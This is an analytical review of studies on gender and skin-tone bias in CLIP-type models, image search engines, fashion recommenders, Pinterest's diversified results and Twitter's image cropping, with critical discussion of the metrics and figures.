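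This example is invented, because none of these model comparisons counted the people in a pool before and after filtering. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study by Pouget and others, cited by Al Sahili and colleagues, which found that keeping only English captions creates cultural and socioeconomic blind spots. This filtering probably removes many pictures from poorer countries, but the finding is not evidence of which genders or skin tones a quality filter excludes.

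### SigLIP 2

Google DeepMind filtered the training data for SigLIP 2, a family of CLIP-type models released in 2025, to reduce bias. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that they trained the models on WebLI, using the filters from Alabdulmohsin's experiments. They took 90% of the image-text pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages.

One test measured how often a model linked a random picture, such as one of a car, with men rather than women. The original SigLIP chose men 85.5% of the time, 35.5 points above an even split. For a SigLIP 2 model of the same size, the excess was 7.3 points. SigLIP 2 also has new training objectives and more multilingual data, so its data filters may not account for all of this large improvement.

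The earlier experiments had also found that a general lean towards men was the easiest bias to correct. The filters were meant to weaken links between gender and occupation as well, but neither of the paper's two fairness results measures those links. The other result is accuracy on household objects by family income and on everyday objects by world region, where Tschannen and colleagues found little or no benefit over the original SigLIP.

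An outside audit, *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), was less favourable. It tested SigLIP 2 and three other multilingual models in ten languages. SigLIP 2 reduced skew in stereotypes about warmth (such as "trustworthy") and power (such as "powerless"). But it kept the crime associations found in English, and they were stronger in Xhosa, for which few captions exist. It also carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender.

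The audit's broadest claim, that every multilingual model has more gender skew than its English-only counterpart, should be treated with caution. In an earlier version of *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, which covered only the other three models, the text and tables are inconsistent. The text gives one of those models, NLLB-CLIP, a gender skew of 2.58 for crime labels in English. The table of results by language lists 2.58 as its racial skew and 0.07 as its gender skew, far below the 1.19 of the English-only CLIP with the same encoder size.

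## Bias in image search from a text query

An image search engine built on a CLIP-type model embeds the query, ranks the pictures in its catalogue by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's, and shows the highest-ranked ones. A picture's rank depends only on how many others score higher, so a difference in score too small to change a classification label can still change who appears on the first page.

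### How a small difference fills the top of the list

Suppose a catalogue holds 10,000 pictures of male chefs and 10,000 of female chefs. Each group's scores for the query "a chef" follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the average is 0.25 for the men and 0.24 for the women. The scores overlap so much that a randomly chosen picture of a woman outscores a randomly chosen picture of a man 36% of the time.

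| Score needed to appear | Men shown | Women shown | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.26 | 3,085 | 1,587 | 66% |
| 0.29 | 228 | 62 | 79% |
| 0.30 | 62 | 14 | 82% |

Shorter lists of search results are more skewed toward one group, because a slightly higher average similarity score for that group has the largest effect among the highest scores. The same effect makes false match rates differ widely between groups in face matching.

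### Bias@K

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, proposed a measure of this skew called Bias@K. For a query *c*, they count the pictures among the top *K* that show only men and those that show only women, and ignore the rest:

Δ*ₖ*(*c*) = (men − women) / (men + women)

If no picture shows only one gender, Δ is 0. Bias@K is the average of Δ over all queries. It runs from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), and a score of 0.4 means about 70% of the gendered pictures show men. In the chef example, the top 290 pictures score (228 − 62)/290, or 0.57.

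The researchers made queries by removing gender from the captions of COCO and Flickr30K, a similar collection. For instance, "A man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". They tested CLIP and an older model, SCAN, which they trained on each collection's training pictures. To try to correct the bias in SCAN, they balanced the genders of the wrong answers that the model learns to reject. For CLIP, they deleted the 20% of the embedding's numbers that carried the most information about gender.

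| Pictures searched | Model | Bias@10 | Bias@10 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 1,000 at a time | SCAN | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| COCO, 1,000 at a time | CLIP | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| COCO, all 5,000 | SCAN | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| COCO, all 5,000 | CLIP | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Flickr30K, 1,000 | SCAN | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Flickr30K, 1,000 | CLIP | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The corrections reduced accuracy only slightly. On Flickr30K, CLIP ranked the right picture in its top ten for 93.6% of captions before the correction and 91.3% after it.

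Wang and colleagues describe the original scores as severe gender bias in the models, but Bias@K does not adjust for the proportion of men and women in the collection. Zhao and colleagues counted twice as many men as women in COCO, and a random draw from such a collection would score about 0.33, higher than either model's score. The comparison is rough because Zhao's team counted people, while Bias@K is calculated from counts of pictures. Still, the COCO results are not evidence that the models add to the skew already in the pictures.

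The measure also depends on how many results are counted. Scores rise between Bias@1 and Bias@10, for example from 0.09 to 0.26 for CLIP on the smaller COCO sets. A picture without a clear gender counts as zero when it is the only result but is ignored in a list of ten, so the rise does not mean that the bias is worse further down the list. Opposite biases cancel out, so an engine that returned only men for half the queries and only women for the other half would score zero.

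The gender labels came from words in the captions and often differ from what annotators see in the picture. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested CLIP on Google results for 100 occupations, using gender labels from crowd workers. The average similarity between a picture and the occupation's name differed by 0.0111 between men and women, regardless of which was higher. This is about the same as the difference in the chef example, though its effect on the first page of results depends on how widely the scores vary within each gender. Some of the difference is also due to chance, because a few occupations have hardly any pictures of one gender.

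### Whether association scores predict search results

Association tests measure a model's embeddings, but search users see only the results. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) examined how well association scores predict search results for BLIP-2 and for a small and a large version of CLIP.

The researchers made more faces by blending pairs of portraits from the same group in the Chicago Face Database, then sampled 1,000 for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. They also used about 20,000 English words that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant, placed in neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy".

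A portrait's association score is its average similarity to the 25 most pleasant words minus its average similarity to the 25 most unpleasant ones, divided by the standard deviation of all 50 similarities.

The researchers then used the same portrait as a query, retrieved the 500 closest sentences and averaged the pleasantness of their words. This gave two numbers for each of the 1,000 portraits in a group. A rank correlation measures how similarly the two numbers order the portraits, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

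Other experiments used text as the query, replaced the words with 900 photographs that people had rated for pleasantness, or replaced the portraits with phrases naming a group. There were eight experiments in all, and four were baselines that involved no stereotype.

| What the experiment compared | Image as query | Text as query |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: pleasant items retrieving pleasant items | 0.84 | 0.87 |
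| Baseline: a group retrieving the same group | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Groups retrieving pleasant or unpleasant items | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant items retrieving groups | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The two pleasantness baselines ran once for each of the three models, and the other six experiments ran once for each combination of model and group, with six groups, for a total of 114 analyses (2 × 3 + 6 × 3 × 6). The mean correlation was 0.83 (standard deviation 0.10), and leaving out the baselines hardly changes it.

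One objection is that both numbers are calculated from the same similarities. If a portrait is closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, its 500 nearest words will tend to be pleasant, because the search sorts the same scores that the association test averages. The 50 test words are also among the 20,000 words searched. A high correlation between the two numbers therefore mainly shows that the test words are a fair sample of the full list.

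Ghate and colleagues anticipate the objection that the relationship is trivial and reply that it varies between groups. When words naming a group retrieved pleasant or unpleasant photographs, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. When words naming a group retrieved portraits, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. The researchers suggest that texts mention Black and Asian men less often, so the models represent them less consistently. They also suggest that "White women" is a weak label because writers usually just say "women".

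The differences show that one number cannot simply be used in place of the other, but not that the association test captures anything beyond the similarities that the search sorts. A correlation also falls when the scores within a group are close together, because small errors can then change their order. This could produce differences between groups even if bias spreads in the same way in each.

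A more serious limit is that the correlations compare items within one group. A high value for Black women means that the portraits with the most negative association scores also retrieve the most negative words. It does not measure how much worse the results are for Black women than for White women. The searches also differ from ordinary use because they return 500 of 900 photographs, while people ordinarily look at perhaps 15 results.

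The researchers found that the association scores themselves differed by group, with Black women and Black men having the most negative scores and Asian women the most positive. But in Ghate's larger comparison of 131 CLIP-type models, photographs of Black people were on average closer to pleasant words than photographs of the other groups were. Ghate's newer figures combine tests on portraits with tests on phrases naming a group, which may explain the disagreement.

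The link is weaker once developers train a model further for a particular task. Ghate and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabello and others in which biases in vision-language models' embeddings did not consistently match biases in the fine-tuned models' output. In language models, Cao and others found only a weak correlation between the two. Steed and others found that reducing bias in language models before fine-tuning did little to reduce discriminatory results afterwards. Fine-tuning can teach a model new associations from the task's own data. An association score is therefore a reasonable warning about a search tool that uses CLIP unchanged, but a poor guide to a commercial engine trained on other data.

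### Gender in public search engines

Researchers cannot inspect the embeddings of Google or Bing, so they run searches and count who appears. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, downloaded the top 100 Google results for 96 occupations in July 2013 and had three crowd workers label each picture. They dropped occupations whose pictures were hard to label, such as "firefighter", which returned many dark silhouettes, and "dishwasher", which returned machines. They compared the results for the remaining 45 with US employment statistics.

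For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, their model predicted that 45% of the people in the results would be women. They found weaker evidence that the results exaggerated existing gender imbalances. The two effects added up in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancelled in female-dominated ones. Raters thought people of an occupation's minority gender looked less professional, and many of the female "construction workers" were sexualised models.

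*Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Pew Research Center, 2018) used software to label gender in more than 10,000 pictures for 105 occupations. Men were over-represented in the pictures for most of the jobs, and women tended to appear lower in the results. But the results did not exaggerate gender segregation overall. One gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, while one gender dominated the pictures for only 21%, according to HR Dive.

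The largest audit is by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for 3,495 social categories, from "banker" to "neighbour", using accounts with no search history. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the same scale as Bias@K. They scored text by measuring how close each category's name was to male and female words in embeddings trained on Google News.

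Across the 2,986 categories with both scores, images averaged 0.14 and text 0.03. That comparison depends on how one matches the scales, because a text score of 1 means only the most male category in the collection, but the result held under other ways of matching them. The comparison with the workforce is easier to interpret. Across 685 occupations, images averaged 0.15 (about 42.5% women), compared with 0.08 (about 46% women) for US employment figures.

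More recent audits have found small gaps in both directions. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) examined searches for candidates before the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, searched for parliaments in 56 countries. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* covered one medical specialty.

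| Audit | Subject of the searches | Women in results | Women in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Occupations split evenly by gender | 45% | 50% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | 685 occupations | 42.5% | 46% |
| *Campaigning through the lens of Google* | Swiss candidates | 38.7% | 42.5% |
| Rohrbach and colleagues | Lower or single chambers of parliament | 29.2% | 26.7% (world average) |
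| *Demographic Disparities* | Ophthalmologists | 36% | 27% (US) |

The figure for parliaments may be too low, because Rohrbach and colleagues used Amazon's Rekognition to label gender. In portraits of cricketers, Rekognition mislabelled women more often than men, especially women from the Global South.

Average results therefore stay within ten percentage points of the real proportions, and usually within five. Whether that is fair depends on the standard. A page with 29% women accurately reflects the world's parliaments but is far from an equal split, which is the standard for Bias@K. Individual searches can also be much less accurate than the average. In the Swiss audit, searches specifically for female candidates returned as many men as women.

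### Skin tone in public search engines

Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, repeated the searches for the 96 occupations in December 2019 and had crowd workers judge skin type as well as gender. Women appeared in 45% of the pictures, up from 37% in the earlier collection. The workers judged skin to be lighter (Fitzpatrick types I to III) in 52% of the pictures and darker (types IV to VI) in 10%, and could not agree on a type for most of the rest. Dark-skinned women appeared in 3% of the pictures. For 35 of the 96 occupations, the top 100 pictures included no dark-skinned person of the gender less common in that job.

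Occupations are a small part of what people look up in image searches. For *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) collected 54,070 different image queries from 643 US residents. Only 1,481 were searches for people that named no one and included no word for race or gender, and almost a third of those were about fashion. The researchers ran the queries on Google and Bing in August 2022, and crowd workers labelled the faces in the top 15 results for 220 of the queries.

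On both engines, the most common skin tone was 2 on the ten-point Monk scale, and about two-thirds of the pictures showed tone 3 or lighter. The balance of men and women did not differ measurably from equal. The labellers, who were mostly light-skinned, agreed much less about skin tone than about gender, and their labels correlated weakly with their own skin tone. Labelling errors could shift the average by a tone or so but could hardly produce so strong a concentration of light tones.

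These results are harder to compare with the real population because no census records skin tone. Gleason and colleagues compare their averages with the middle of the Monk scale, which is not the average of any population. But some users evidently find the default results unrepresentative. According to the study's regression, Black women include the word "Black" in about 10% of their queries about people, compared with 1% for other women.

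### Stock, ranking and clicks

An audit can show that few women or dark-skinned people appear in the results without showing why. The web may hold few such pictures, the ranking model may score them lower, or users may click on them less, which causes the engine to rank them lower. If two-thirds of the available pictures of chefs show men, an engine that favors neither gender will return two-thirds men, but an engine that slightly favors men can return the same share from a balanced set of pictures.

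In 2016, users noticed that a Google image search for "three black teenagers" returned police mugshots, while one for white teenagers returned pictures of cheerful young people. According to *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), Google answered that the results reflected which pictures were on the web and how people described them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company could check it.

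Some evidence helps separate the effect of the ranking from that of the available pictures. Celis and Keswani re-ranked the Google pictures they had collected, using a method that favours resemblance to a small, varied set of reference faces. The share of pictures showing an occupation's less common gender rose from about 30% to 45%, but the share of dark-skinned people, among those with a skin-type label, rose only from 16% to 17%. Re-ranking the same pictures could therefore do a lot about gender bias but little about skin-tone bias, probably because the collection had too few dark-skinned people to promote. The similarity between Google's and Bing's results also suggests that the available pictures are a cause, since otherwise both companies' ranking models would need to have the same fault.

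Clicks are the least studied of the three. Kay and colleagues asked people to choose one of eight pictures to illustrate an occupation for a business presentation. People more often chose someone of the gender more common in that job, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional or attractive the pictures looked. A search engine that learns from such choices would drift towards stereotypes even if its embeddings had no fault. Guilbeault and colleagues used an account with no history, which removes the effect of one user's past clicks but not the effect of other users' clicks.

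### What the results do to viewers

Skewed image results can change what people believe, at least briefly. Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people a page of eight pictures with an altered gender balance and asked again. The page accounted for about 7% of the new estimate, and their first estimate accounted for most of the rest. By that weighting, replacing a page showing only men with one showing only women would raise the estimate by about seven percentage points. The effect is small partly because people already had a good idea of the true figures.

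The effect may be larger where people know less. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed participants invented search pages for little-known professions. Those who saw more balanced pages were more likely to think of the profession as female and chose to hire more women. In experiments with 1,388 people, Rohrbach and colleagues found that pages with few women or non-white politicians lowered viewers' estimates of these groups' share of seats by about ten points. Those pages were deliberately more skewed than the real Google results in the same paper, so the experiments show an effect that a search engine could have, which may differ from Google's actual effect.

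Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned 423 Americans to look up occupations in Google Images, look them up in Google News, or search for unrelated things such as apples. Each person in the first two groups uploaded a picture or a description for 22 occupations. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ratings were 0.06 further from neutral after image searches than after text searches or unrelated ones. Text searches had no effect. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

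This is good evidence that pictures strengthen gender associations, because participants were randomly assigned to see them. But the study measured the strength of associations, not their accuracy, and a stronger association of nursing with women may be more accurate. Participants also chose which pictures to upload, so their own expectations influenced what they saw.

The participants also took an Implicit Association Test, which measured how strongly they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger association than the group with unrelated searches, both immediately and three days later, but not a significantly stronger one than the text group. Guilbeault and colleagues call this result suggestive because scores on the test were less stable across their two studies than the direct ratings. None of these experiments measured the cumulative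 effect of years of everyday searching.

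## Skin tone and gender in visual search and recommendation

Shoppers can upload a photograph to find similar clothes, and online shops can use a product's photograph to choose what else to recommend. The photograph may show a person as well as a garment, and the results may then resemble the person. Few studies have tested for this, and the most informative ones date from 2019 to 2023.

### A fashion recommender tested for skin tone

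Khaziev and colleagues at the company True Fit ran their ImageNet-trained recommender on 51,740 photographs from DeepFashion, a public collection that resembles an online clothing catalogue. The system returned six recommendations for each photograph. The researchers sorted the photographs into six skin tones by ITA.

Recommendations have distribution parity if they show each skin tone in the same share as the catalogue does, whatever the skin tone in the query. The risk ratio measures the departure from parity for a tone *z*:

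RR(*z*) = (share of tone *z* in the results when the query shows tone *z*) / (share of tone *z* in the catalogue)

A risk ratio of 1 means parity, and a higher ratio means the results tend to repeat the query's skin tone. In the table, the share of results is the catalogue share multiplied by the risk ratio.

| Skin tone in the query | Pictures in catalogue | Share of catalogue | Risk ratio | Share of results with the same tone |
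|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 234 | 0.45% | 8.41 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 1,963 | 3.8% | 2.79 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 5,904 | 11.4% | 1.54 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 13,121 | 25.4% | 1.15 | 29.2% |
| 5 | 21,123 | 40.8% | 1.10 | 44.9% |
| 6 (lightest) | 9,395 | 18.2% | 1.38 | 25.1% |

The 234 pictures of models with the darkest skin tone produced 1,404 recommendations. About 53 of those also showed models with the darkest tone, compared with about six if the recommendations had matched the catalogue's mix of skin tones. The remaining 96% or so showed models with lighter skin.

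The ratio is much higher for the darkest tone (8.41) than for the lightest mostly because the darkest tone is so rare in the catalogue. A tone that fills 40.8% of the catalogue can't have a ratio above 2.45, because its share of the results can't exceed 100%. In percentage points, the excess is larger for the lightest tone (6.9) than for the darkest (3.4).

Most of the ratios in the table are close to what they would be if 7% of the results always shared the query's tone and the rest came from the catalogue at random. The ratios for tones 2 to 6 would then be 2.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3. The ratio for the darkest tone would be 16.4, about twice the measured one. The results therefore give no sign that the network links pictures of dark-skinned people to each other more strongly than it links pictures of light-skinned people to each other.

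### Repeated photographs and lighting

The network may be matching views of the same garment on the same model, rather than responding to skin tone at all. The catalogue contains several such views, and a good visual search should find them. If a front view of a dress retrieves the side view, the result will usually have the same skin tone label. By the 7% rule, one such repeat in every two or three pages of six results could produce most of the ratios.

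Khaziev and colleagues also ran the search on 1,812 front views of women's dresses, which should remove most of the repeats.

| Skin tone in the query | Dress pictures | Risk ratio, dresses | Risk ratio, full catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 2 | 0 | 8.41 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 182 | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 469 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 821 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 6 (lightest) | 298 | 1.22 | 1.38 |

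Every ratio was smaller, but those for tones 3 to 5 hardly changed, so repeated views of one garment are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The subset has only two pictures for the darkest tone, too few to support a conclusion about it. The ratio for tone 2 cannot be distinguished from parity, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.97 to 4.19.

The same model may still appear in several dresses, in the same pose and studio. Lighting is another possible cause, because two pictures taken in dim light may have similar embeddings and similar ITA values even if the models' real skin tones differ. The ITA labels are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 6.2° between views of the same product. Random errors would hide some of the effect by giving different labels to pictures of the same person, while errors from shared lighting would exaggerate it.

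A better test would put the same garments on people with different skin tones, under the same lighting, and check whether the recommended garments change. This would also measure the harm to shoppers more directly, since a recommender that matches the person wearing the garment is presumably worse at matching the garment itself.

The researchers compared their ratios with the "80% rule" from American discrimination law, which would treat anything between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. In the full catalogue, only tones 4 and 5 pass. But the researchers acknowledge that nothing links this threshold to the point at which shoppers notice a bias. Tests on small catalogues can also miss a bias. In simulations, the overall test needed about 400 to 600 pictures to reliably detect a bias at the 80% limit, and tests of a single rare tone needed more.

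Khaziev and colleagues report that removing the skin pixels before the search, or using embeddings from a fashion classifier trained on more varied models, reduced the bias significantly. They give no figures for either remedy.

Even perfect distribution parity would do little for dark-skinned models. With a 0.45% share, one would appear about once in every 37 pages of six results. Parity stops a recommender from sorting people by skin tone, but it does not correct a shortage in the catalogue.

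### Pinterest's diversified results

Pinterest, a service where people search for and save pictures, wanted its top fashion and beauty results to include every range of skin tone, regardless of the proportions in its catalogue. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company changed its search, its product recommendations and the first page that new users see. A computer vision model assigns each picture with visible skin to a range of skin tones (four in the paper's example). The system does not try to infer the user's own skin tone or ethnicity.

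The researchers measured success with this formula:

Div@*k* = (1/|*Q*|) Σ_*q* ∏ᵢ 𝟙[*d*ᵢ ∈ *R*ₖ(*q*)]

Here *Q* is the set of queries and *R*ₖ(*q*) is the top *k* results for query *q*, skipping pictures without visible skin. The term in brackets is 1 if skin-tone range *d*ᵢ appears among those results and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when every range appears, so Div@*k* is the share of queries whose top *k* results include every range. Pinterest used *k* = 10. One picture per range is enough, so a page with seven pictures from the lightest range and one from each of the other three counts as fully diverse.

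The first method re-ranks the results by splitting the ranked pictures into one list per skin-tone range. It takes the best picture from each list, then the second best from each, and so on. Pictures without a skin tone, or below a minimum relevance score, keep their places. This method is fast, but it ignores how much less relevant a promoted picture may be, as long as the picture meets the minimum score.

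A determinantal point process weighs relevance against variety. It looks for the set of pictures *Y* with the highest value of

2θ Σ *u*ᵢ + log det(*S*_*Y*)

where *u*ᵢ is a picture's relevance score, *S*_*Y* is a table of how similar the chosen pictures are in skin tone, and θ sets the weight of relevance. The determinant, det, is a number that shrinks as the pictures become more alike. For two pictures with similarity *s*, it is 1 − *s*².

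Suppose the first result shows light skin, and the system must choose between another light-skinned picture (*s* = 0.9) and a dark-skinned one (*s* = 0.1). The variety term is log 0.19, or −1.66, for the light-skinned picture and log 0.99, or −0.01, for the dark-skinned one. With θ = 1, the system picks the light-skinned picture only if its relevance score is at least 0.83 higher. With θ = 5, a difference of 0.17 is enough. Finding the exact best set of pictures would take too long, so the system adds one picture at a time and compares it only with the last few it has chosen.

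Re-ranking cannot promote pictures that the search never found. Pinterest first narrows billions of pictures to hundreds or thousands of candidates, and all of them may show similar skin. The search runs on many machines, each of which passes on only its nearest matches. In bucketed retrieval, each machine also passes on the nearest matches it has found in each skin-tone range. This keeps pictures that the system would otherwise discard, and it takes much less computation than enlarging the whole search.

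Pinterest tested these changes in randomised experiments that lasted at least three weeks. The experiments on search and product recommendations had a few million users per group. The table gives the main results for the US or the company's general rollout.

| Where | Change tested | Compared with | Effect on Div@*k* | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Re-ranking by turns | No diversification | +250% | Positive |
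| Search | Determinantal point process | Re-ranking by turns | Minor | Positive |
| Related products | Re-ranking by turns | No diversification | +270% | Neutral |
| Related products | Determinantal point process | Re-ranking by turns | Small decrease | Clicks and saves up more than 5% |
| Related products | Bucketed retrieval | Existing system | About +1% | Not reported |
| New users' first page | Re-ranking by turns | No diversification | +650% | Neutral |

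Pinterest did not disclose the starting values, but Div@*k* can't exceed 100%, so a rise of 250% means it started at 29% or less. At the start, for at least 71% of the search queries in the experiment, the top ten pictures with visible skin must have lacked at least one skin-tone range. The same calculation gives a starting value of at most 27% for related products and 13% for new users' first page.

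The experiments are good evidence that re-ranking greatly changes who appears without driving users away. In earlier research on Google, re-ranking a fixed set of occupation pictures barely raised the share of dark-skinned people. Pinterest had billions of pictures to draw on, which probably explains most of the difference.

The gain of more than 5% in clicks and saves came from replacing re-ranking by turns with a method that produced slightly less diversity, which suggests that taking strict turns slightly reduced relevance. Compared with no diversification, diversification had a positive effect in search and a neutral one elsewhere. Bucketed retrieval raised diversity among the candidates by 8%, but very little of that increase reached the final results.

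The company also evaluated its own system, apparently using the same skin-tone labels to guide the re-ranking and to measure its success. If the vision model mistook light skin in shadow for dark skin, the system would promote those pictures and Div@*k* would still rise. Staff compared results before and after each change, which offers some protection, but an outside team with its own annotators would provide a stronger check.

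Silva and colleagues suggest that more varied results could also improve future training data, because users can click only on what they see. Conversely, product pictures that lack variety can bias the data that shops collect. Wan and Ni (2019), in *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*, studied collaborative filtering, which recommends products from patterns in what customers have bought or rated. On data from two online retailers, they found that these patterns were related to the human model in the product picture. For example, a woman who would like motorcycle gear may ignore it if the advertisements show only men, which leaves the recommender with fewer examples of women who want it. A recommender can therefore be biased by product photographs even if it never processes an image.

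### Visual search for non-binary clothing

Jaiswal and Mukherjee (2021), in *Marching with the Pink Parade*, tested whether visual search works equally well for clothes that do not fit the usual men's and women's categories. They collected 112 pictures from Pinterest with searches such as "mens jeans" and "androgynous clothing". They worked with a fashion expert to sort the clothes into men's, women's and non-binary. They then uploaded each picture to Amazon's StyleSnap and two smaller services, Beagle.Vision and Lykdat, and kept the top five results.

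Fifteen volunteers rated how relevant the results were to the query, from 1 to 5.

| Clothing in the query | Amazon | Beagle.Vision | Lykdat | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 3.65 | 3.54 | 4.09 | 3.89 |
| Women's | 3.43 | 3.64 | 4.06 | 3.74 |
| Non-binary | 2.75 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 3.35 |

All three services did worst on non-binary clothing. The combined averages are higher than the separate ones would suggest, because searches that returned nothing were apparently counted as zero in the separate averages. If so, the table implies about eleven empty searches, which matches the 55 results missing from the study's total. Some of Amazon's low score may therefore reflect empty searches rather than poor results.

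The study does not show why the services did worse on non-binary clothing. They may have learned from pictures sorted into men's and women's clothes, or their catalogues may contain fewer similar items. One observation suggests that the wearer's gender affects the results. Amazon recognised dungarees on women, but for dungarees on men it returned overalls for shipyard workers and beekeepers. The researchers describe this as anecdotal, and the garments may have differed.

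The ratings also depend on who the raters were. Of the 15 raters, eight identified as female, seven as male and none as non-binary, the group whose shopping the study was meant to assess. When asked which gender the recommended clothes suited, men chose "male only" for 76% of the results for men's clothing, while women chose it for 49%.

Jaiswal and Mukherjee also claim that the services rank non-binary results haphazardly, because the order of the results correlated negatively with the ratings. This is weak evidence. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.11 for every service and every kind of clothing, so the order was almost unrelated to the ratings for men's and women's clothes too. The finding of lower relevance scores is better supported.

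### Whom Twitter's crop kept

A feed also controls which part of a picture people see. From 2018, Twitter used a neural network to crop pictures for its previews. The network, trained on eye-tracking data, scored points in a picture by how likely people were to look at them, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the crop kept a white person and removed a Black one.

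Twitter had tested for racial and gender bias with 200 comparisons for each pair of groups and found none, according to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. But with 200 comparisons, chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the test at Twitter with 10,000 comparisons per pair. They placed photographs of two celebrities side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. An unbiased model would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives these departures from an even split:

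| Comparison | Favoured group | Departure from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 points |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 points |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 points |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 points |

The reported margin of error is one point, but it accounts only for variation from the random pairing of pictures. The set had 213 pictures of white women, and each appeared about 47 times in every comparison with another group. A different set of celebrities could change the result by more than one point.

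The researchers then scored each picture on its own and compared the highest scores. Women kept their advantage, but the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. The model's scores evidently depended on the combined picture as well as the face. One suggested cause is contrast, since light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in the photographs, and dark eyes stand out more against light skin.

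In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane ran an outside test of Twitter's cropping model and similar ones from Google and Apple. They placed two portraits from the Chicago Face Database at opposite ends of a very tall picture. The table shows how often each face stayed in the crop in 500 trials. In the rest of Google's trials, the crop landed on the empty space between the faces.

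| Faces compared | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman / Black woman | 409 / 91 | 180 / 209 | 104 / 396 |
| White man / Black man | 294 / 206 | 128 / 265 | 137 / 363 |
| White woman / white man | 351 / 149 | 119 / 287 | 183 / 317 |
| Black woman / Black man | 269 / 231 | 120 / 294 | 339 / 161 |

Twitter's model chose the white woman over the Black woman 82% of the time, a far larger gap than the company had found. Dark backgrounds can't explain this result, because the database's photos have white ones. Google's and Apple's models favoured Black faces over white ones of the same gender. But when one of Twitter's users informally tested its model on 92 pairs from the same face database, it favoured Black people. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing the picture's shape, lighting or background could completely change which group was favoured. We can therefore infer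 little about ordinary use from the individual percentages, though none of the models treated the groups equally in the outside test.

Users had also complained that the crop focused on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues found that at most three in 100 crops missed the head, for women and men alike, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues found body-centred crops in 138 of 336 full-length pictures of women at red-carpet events, having chosen tall pictures with logos in the background. The two results are compatible, since both teams found that text and logos could draw the crop away from the face. The red-carpet set contained no pictures of men for comparison, but a woman whose head is cut out of the preview suffers the same harm whether a logo or her body attracted the crop.

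Choosing the highest-scoring point amplifies small differences in score. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.50, the crop shows the first one every time anyone posts the picture. Yee and colleagues considered choosing points at random in proportion to their scores, but that would make previews unpredictable. They recommended giving users control instead, and in May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs of standard proportions in full.

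### How little is known about current recommenders

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2019 fashion test on a current recommender, although the technology has changed. *KiseKloset for Fashion Retrieval and Recommendation* (2025), for example, describes a system that uses CLIP to combine a picture of a garment with a shopper's written request. CLIP's embeddings contain more information about gender and race than is needed to find a dress, but this doesn't show how often that information changes a recommendation.

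The designers of the same system varied its results to keep shoppers interested. Half the list consists of the best matches, a quarter comes from ranks 10 to 100, and the last quarter comes from ranks 500 to 1,000. The more distant matches would probably also look less like the person in the query image. An audit of the embeddings alone would miss this effect.

The closest recent evidence is in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), by Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia. They used CLIP to find the pictures most similar to a query and gave them, with their captions, to a multimodal model as examples for captioning. The pool had 538 pictures of men and 267 of women, and the retrieved examples reflected this imbalance. Choosing similar pictures reduced gender bias no more than choosing at random. This supports the idea that image retrieval reproduces the makeup of its catalogue,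 but the study did not test recommendations to people.

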